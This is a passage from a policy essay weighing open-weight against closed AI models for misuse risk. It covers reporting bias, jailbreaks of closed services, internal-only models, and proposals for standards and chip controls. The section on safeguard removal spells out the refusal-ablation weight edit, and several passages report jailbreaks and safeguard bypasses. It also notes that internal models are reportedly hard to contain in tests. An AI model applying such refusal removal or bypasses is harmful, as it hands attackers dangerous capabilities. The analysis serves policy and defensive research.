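The apparent preference for commercial models partly reflects who does the reporting. Providers can search their customers' requests, but no one receives a record of how a downloaded model is used. Suppose attackers carried out 1,000 operations with closed services and 1,000 with downloaded models, and investigators recognised 10% of the first group and 1% of the second. The public record would then contain 100 cases involving closed services and 10 involving downloaded models.

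In 2026, Google uncovered a plan by criminals who had an exploit for a previously unknown flaw. The exploit let them get past two-step login on a popular administration tool. Google was highly confident that an AI model had helped find the flaw and write the exploit, because the code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. Google didn't believe the model was Gemini, but didn't identify which model it was. If it was an open-weight model, there may be no record of how the attackers used it.

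Providers also choose what to publish. Anthropic says its September cases are the most notable and novel it found, not typical ones. It publishes in unusual detail, so Claude probably accounts for a larger share of publicly reported misuse than of actual misuse. A company with few investigators will have few cases to report and may look safer as a result.

Even a thorough provider sees only part of an operation. It may learn that someone prepared a network of fake news sites but not whether anyone read them. It also has fewer records to search when a customer has a no-retention agreement, and the platform for life scientists used a no-retention service to hide its requests.

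The companies also have an interest in the conclusions. Anthropic found no hacking misuse of its Fable or Mythos models and points to their stronger safeguards. The safeguards may explain the result, but so may limited access. Fable 5 was available for only about nine weeks of the nine months that Anthropic's report covers, and only vetted customers could use Mythos. Because flagged Fable 5 requests go to an Opus model, some attackers who tried Fable may also have been counted as misusers of Opus.

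Evidence from outside the providers is therefore especially useful. In *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!*, Biasini (2026) analysed prompts that the security company Cisco Talos collected from attackers' own computers running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor or Gemini. They include requests that a provider might have missed, but they can't show how popular downloaded models are, since the analysis concerns cloud services. Attackers whose files a security company could read are also probably among the less careful.

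Most of the public record has been checked even less. Only 57 of the 289 attacks on Miessler's list were reported by two or more independent publishers.

### Why there are few recorded catastrophes

There could be few recorded catastrophes because safeguards work, because few people want to cause one, or because the models add little to what such people could already do. The record alone can't separate these explanations. Suppose that, over some period, the expected number of catastrophes is the number of would-be attackers, multiplied by the share who get past the safeguards and by the chance that each of those then succeeds. Three very different sets of invented numbers give the same result:

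| Explanation | Would-be attackers | Share who get past safeguards | Chance of success after that | Expected catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards work | 1,000 | 1% | 5% | 0.5 |
| Attackers are few | 10 | 100% | 5% | 0.5 |
| Models add little | 1,000 | 100% | 0.05% | 0.5 |

In each case there is about a 60% chance of seeing no catastrophe. But removing the safeguards would raise the expected number of catastrophes from 0.5 to 50 in the first case and leave it unchanged in the other two.

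The answer probably differs by type of harm. There are many hackers, and many of them got help from closed services. The models let them work faster and attack more victims, but the crimes were mostly familiar ones on a larger scale. For biological weapons, there is no public case of someone with a clear intention to kill getting past a frontier model's safeguards. Strong safeguards could explain this, as could a shortage of people who want to try.

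Any change in serious attacks after an open-weight model catches up would help show how much the safeguards on closed services had prevented. If the safeguards were holding back many capable attackers, serious attacks should rise once those attackers can download a substitute. If attacks don't rise, the safeguards probably prevented less than their makers hoped.

In October 2026, about two months after the date Z.ai had set for releasing GLM-5.3's weights, so many critical software flaws came to light in one week that people called it "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, described it as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise, and reported that the people who respond to break-ins were under strain. But defenders also use AI to find flaws, so the disclosures could have come from their work as much as from attackers'. To tell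 whether open weights were responsible, investigators would need to know which models the attackers used, and Miessler's list gives no model for more than half of its entries.

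## What secret weights add, and where protection should be placed

Even when safeguards leak, keeping weights secret generally provides most of the protection against crimes that need long, heavy or repeated use of a model. The provider can repair, monitor or switch off a jailbroken service, but nobody can do this to a downloaded model. For someone who needs a few good answers once, however, a jailbreak may be almost as useful as a download.

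### A jailbroken service and a downloaded model

| | Jailbroken closed service | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | The provider can switch it off for everyone within hours | Impossible, because copies survive |
| Repair | The provider can fix it for all users at once | The developer can publish a fix, but attackers keep the old version |
| Logging | The provider can keep records, unless it has agreed not to | Only the user or a hosting company has records |
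| Rate limits | The provider caps each account | Only hardware and money limit use |
| Removal of safeguards | Lasts until the provider fixes the jailbreak | Permanent |
| Use at scale | Takes many accounts, bought or stolen | Takes chips, owned or rented |

The provider's advantages help only if the provider uses them. When xAI answered a report of a universal jailbreak with an automated email, it gave up much of the benefit of being able to repair its model.

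Logging helps even after safeguards fail, because a provider that finds an attack in its records, as Anthropic did with the 2025 espionage campaign, can warn the victims.

An attacker without a data centre may rent an open-weight model from a hosting company, which could screen requests and close accounts. But AISI points out that these measures can't be applied universally once the weights are public, so an attacker can look for a host that doesn't use them.

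Open-weight models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro are also cheaper to use at scale, but V4 Pro is just as cheap through DeepSeek's API, so the saving doesn't come from downloading the weights. The advantage of downloading them is that nobody can cut off a large job halfway through.

In the earlier example, a provider's safeguards hold for 60 days at a time and take 5 days to repair. A gang that runs scams all year would lose 92% of its working time if it had to use this service instead of an equally good downloaded model. Someone who needs two days of help with a single experiment would be delayed by at most two months, which is less than the measured open-weight lags.

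Secrecy and safeguards depend on each other, so their contributions to protection are hard to separate. A provider can run classifiers around a model only while it controls the computers the model runs on. A provider that keeps the weights secret but has no working safeguards sells the capability to anyone with a payment card. So even if safeguards help set the protective lag, publishing the weights could still do harm.

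Publishing one model's weights may also weaken the safeguards on others. Bengio and colleagues note that attackers may be able to use an open-weight model to find vulnerabilities in similar closed ones. Attackers can experiment on their own copy without a provider watching.

### What removing safeguards from open weights yields

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) measured how much dangerous help an open-weight model gives once someone has removed its refusals. It tested Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion.

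They removed the refusals from some copies by fine-tuning them on 51 harmful requests paired with helpful answers. For others they used refusal ablation, which needs no training. It compares the model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. The difference between them, *r*, is the direction in which the activations shift when the model is about to refuse. Each table of weights *W* that feeds into those activations then becomes

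*W*′ = *W* − (*r r*ᵀ / ‖*r*‖²) *W*

This subtracts the part of *W*'s output that lies along *r*, so the model can no longer produce the shift that leads to a refusal. The edit requires access to the weights, so a customer of a closed service can't make it.

The researchers estimated dangerous capability by multiplying the share of openly harmful requests that the model helped with by its accuracy on a multiple-choice test of related knowledge. The test's questions are mostly harmless. In biology, the original Llama models typically helped with under 5% of the harmful requests. The altered models helped with up to 95%, although their knowledge had hardly changed.

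Accuracy on the biology test rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to 85% for the largest. If removing the refusals raised compliance from 5% to 95% in both models, the smallest model's score (compliance multiplied by accuracy) would rise from 0.03 to 0.52, and the largest model's from 0.04 to 0.81. With the safeguards on, the two models look about equally safe. A developer that tests only the version it publishes will underestimate the risk, and the error grows with the size of the model.

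The method makes small models look more dangerous than they are, because random guessing scores 25% on a test with four options per question. Corrected for guessing, the scores range from about 40% for the smallest model to about 80% for the largest.

Fine-tuning lowered the models' accuracy on harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, but refusal ablation barely changed it. AISI's testers found that the best-defended closed models also stayed almost as accurate after a jailbreak. An attacker who ablates a downloaded model's refusals or jailbreaks a closed model therefore gets most of the model's ability, so the main advantage of downloading is that the attacker keeps the model.

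These Llama and Qwen models are old, and a multiple-choice test is a poor substitute for measuring uplift. A model may know textbook biology and still give bad advice about a real weapon. Dombrowski and colleagues had no realistic test of dangerous advice to use, and publishing one could help attackers.

Some newer models have few safeguards to remove. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got around this by asking again.

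*Beyond the Binary* (2026), which looks for a middle way between open and closed models, recommends research on safeguards that survive tampering and on making models unlearn dangerous knowledge. If either worked well, a developer could publish weights with much less risk. But Dombrowski and colleagues cite later work that found proposed tamper-resistant safeguards fairly brittle.

### Models that stay inside the company

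Secrecy protects best when a company never sells the model. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen sources told her about the companies' internal debates. They said many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be released safely, and some want to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

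If a company doesn't offer a model as a service, criminals can't jailbreak it and rivals can't train on its answers. The capability can still spread through stolen weights or a dishonest or careless insider, and another developer may build something similar within months, whatever the first company does.

Theft would undo the protection completely, because stolen weights are equivalent to a downloaded model in every respect in the table above, and the thief could publish them. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a blog post, judged that the models of its time needed SL3, the third of five security levels, because criminals might steal the weights and spread them. It said only SL5 would give real assurance. Anthropic has said it is highly protected against most attackers, including organised criminals and corporate spies. But its standard did not cover some of the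 people best placed to steal the weights, namely insiders who have, or can request, access to the systems that process them.

The model itself can also do harm without any outside customers, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and her sources describe the strongest internal models as difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in tests.

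Defenders lose something too, since a hospital that isn't allowed to use a model can't use it to look for flaws. Mills describes one solution, in which the companies offer products built on the internal models for particular fields, such as mathematics or science. Outsiders would then get some of the benefit, but the companies would again be selling access to a closed model and would need safeguards on it.

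### How much a delay is worth

Toner argues that trying to prevent the spread of dangerous AI indefinitely is the wrong goal. The best model at any moment needs enormous computing clusters, so a government can track who builds such a model. But a terrorist needs only a model good enough for a particular attack, and an ability that at first requires a world-class cluster often needs only a gaming chip within a couple of years.

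Toner compares this with an imaginary world in which bombs need less uranium every year. Inspectors could begin by watching enrichment plants, but would end up watching anyone with a large enough plot of land, since soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective.

Toner criticizes a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to track chips, lock down weights and build strong safeguards. She doesn't object to those measures as ways to gain time, but she wants governments to use that time for work such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and helping power companies rework their security.

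In Toner's account, preparation time starts when people can clearly forecast a capability, which may be before any model has it. Better forecasts therefore lengthen the preparation time, even if open-weight models arrive no later. For AI that helps novices make known pathogens, she thought preparation should already have started when OpenAI reported that its models were close to giving meaningful help.

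Her account of when the time ends is less convincing. She describes frontier models as private until open equivalents appear, which overlooks jailbreaks of closed services. Jailbreaks make her advice more urgent and give governments another reason to care about safeguards.

Supporters of restriction reply that even a short delay matters when the harm is severe. Suppose defenders need 12 months to prepare for some attack. Until they finish, there is a 1% chance of that attack in each month that terrorists have the capability, and afterwards the chance is negligible. If the protective lag is four months, defenders are exposed for eight months and the total risk is about 8%. Two more months of delay would cut it to about 6%. If the attack would kill a million people, those two months would save about 19,000 lives on average.

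The calculation depends on defenders finishing their preparation. If they never do, the monthly risk continues indefinitely, and the two-month delay only postpones it. Toner and supporters of short delays therefore need each other's policies more than their arguments suggest. She reports that many people who call for nonproliferation turn out to want a delay of only a year or two when she presses them.

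Some developers have acted on this argument, including Anthropic with Project Glasswing. According to Axios, even Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights to test and strengthen the model's controls. Fasano and colleagues could still bypass those controls with simple techniques.

Lambert gives the best reply to defenders of restriction. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got it. But more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, Lambert saw little public evidence of new harm. He concluded that an open-weight Mythos in April would have sped up existing trends in cybercrime but left the world more or less fine. An attacker with a Firefox exploit still has to get people to visit the right website.

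After the "Black October" disclosures, he largely stood by this, but he was nervous about it and no longer sure "fine" was the right word.

We can learn less about April from his evidence than he suggests. By the time criminals could download GLM-5.3, defenders had been using Mythos Preview for more than four months, and Mozilla and others had fixed many of the flaws it found. A quiet September could mean that the capability was never very dangerous, or that the defenders' head start worked.

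### Resilience and the governments that have to build it

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor go further than Toner and call nonproliferation brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. One discovery that made training much cheaper could break it, and a society that had relied on it would be unprepared. They want many separate defences instead, such as payments for people who report software flaws, security tests for schools and hospitals, and controls on dangerous materials.

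Their best historical example is automated tools for finding software flaws. Fuzzers, for example, feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks. For years they have been far better than people at finding flaws, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained the most, partly because they have deeper access to their own systems than attackers do.

Narayanan and Kapoor also treat closed services as part of the spread of AI. They put the gap between frontier and publicly available capabilities at a few months at most, citing both API access and open weights. A government that wanted to prevent proliferation would have to restrict APIs too. They fear that each new model would then bring demands for more government control.

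They are warier of a restriction if it is based on anticipated harm, burdens people other than the wrongdoers, or bypasses the normal political process. The June order against Fable 5 met all three conditions. They are much less worried about testing models before release, which can give defenders more time.

The most serious difficulty, which they raise themselves, is that resilience takes legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, and they think the US government is bad at all of these. If they're right, one might reasonably want a longer delay, because preparation will be slow, as it was for the open-source flaws that Mythos Preview found. The history of fuzzers may also be too reassuring, because a fuzzer only finds flaws, while AI agents can now use them to break into companies.

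Resilience has a clear advantage where a defence works however an attacker gained the capability. A firm that checks orders for synthetic DNA can stop a dangerous order whether the customer used a jailbroken service, a stolen model or a textbook. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that restricting access may help in the short run, so governments can both restrict access and build resilience. The disagreement is mostly about which deserves more money and attention.

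### A minimum standard for services, or controls on chips

FAR.AI would put the protection in the services. In its leaderboard announcement, it argues that an attacker refused by one model will try others, so safety depends on the most weakly defended frontier models the attacker can reach. The cheap jailbreaks it found for Grok and Gemini therefore matter even if other companies defend their models well.

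As a remedy, Timm and colleagues propose a minimum standard. A model should withstand the jailbreaks that an attacker can easily find or assemble from public sources, at least for weapons and hacking. They recommend the kinds of filters and monitors that the best-defended companies already use, so other companies could adopt them without a scientific breakthrough. Governments could refuse to buy models that fail and focus their own testing on the weakest ones.

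GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* also supports this idea, criticizing the lack of an agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models.

A skilled attacker could still break a model that met the standard, as FAR.AI acknowledges, because version 1.0 leaves out adaptive attacks. The larger gap is that the leaderboard covers only closed models. Once an equally capable open-weight model is available, an attacker can use that instead, so the standard's benefit for any given capability lasts about as long as open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

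FAR.AI's own work illustrates the gap. FAR.AI used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write many of the harmful requests for its tests. It then had open-weight models rate some of those requests, because closed models often refused. The researchers had good reasons, but a criminal could use the same models.

Gomes would put the controls in the chips. His argument that closed services have the same fine-tuning weakness is less convincing now that most of the strongest models are unavailable for fine-tuning. His argument about displacement has held up better. If governments restrict open weights without offering an alternative, he expects users to move to foreign providers and unofficial channels that nobody can audit. Countries without large data centres would also become more dependent on foreign companies.

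He therefore proposes chips that keep tamper-resistant records of how people use them. Training runs above a certain size would produce a signed record, the most capable models would run only on approved installations, and the chips would have to check in regularly or lose some of their abilities. Governments could then allow wide access to weights while keeping some oversight.

Gomes's proposal would do little about the misuse he worries about most. His rule for training records has a size threshold, like the European rules he criticises, and a training run that only removes a model's refusals would almost certainly fall below it. Existing chips would also keep working for years without the new controls. The proposal looks more promising for tracking who trains and runs very large models.

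### Measurements that would divide the positions

Most of these writers expect dangerous capabilities to spread eventually, and none considers today's safeguards sufficient. They disagree more about how much harm open weights add beyond what closed services already allow, and about whether defenders will use a delay well.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) acknowledges that the added risk from open weights is unclear. It probably differs a lot by subject. On a test of practical biology knowledge in August 2025, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's frontier closed model, according to Zhang. Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. For the skills on that test, keeping the closed model's weights secret added very little protection.

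A randomised trial could measure the difference directly. Researchers would recruit people of similar skill and ask them to break into a practice network. One group would use the best closed service with its ordinary safeguards, including the account bans that real attackers face. A second would use the best open-weight model with its refusals removed, and a third would have only older tools.

Suppose 10% of people with older tools succeed at a task, and 35% of those with the open-weight model do. If 30% succeed with the closed service, its safeguards prevent little of that gain, and FAR.AI is right to concentrate on services. If only 12% succeed, secret weights and safeguards together prevent most of the gain, which favours restriction. If all three groups did about equally well, neither kind of control would matter much for that task. Adding a group with a weakly guarded closed service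 would help separate the effect of secrecy from that of safeguards.

To find out whether defenders use a delay well, researchers could look at the flaws that Mythos Preview found before June. For each one, they would record when a fix reached users and test whether GLM-5.3 can find the flaw in the old version. If most of the flaws GLM-5.3 can find were fixed before its weights came out, the delay protected users. If most were still unfixed, a longer delay would help only if defenders also learned to work faster or used the extra months to catch up.
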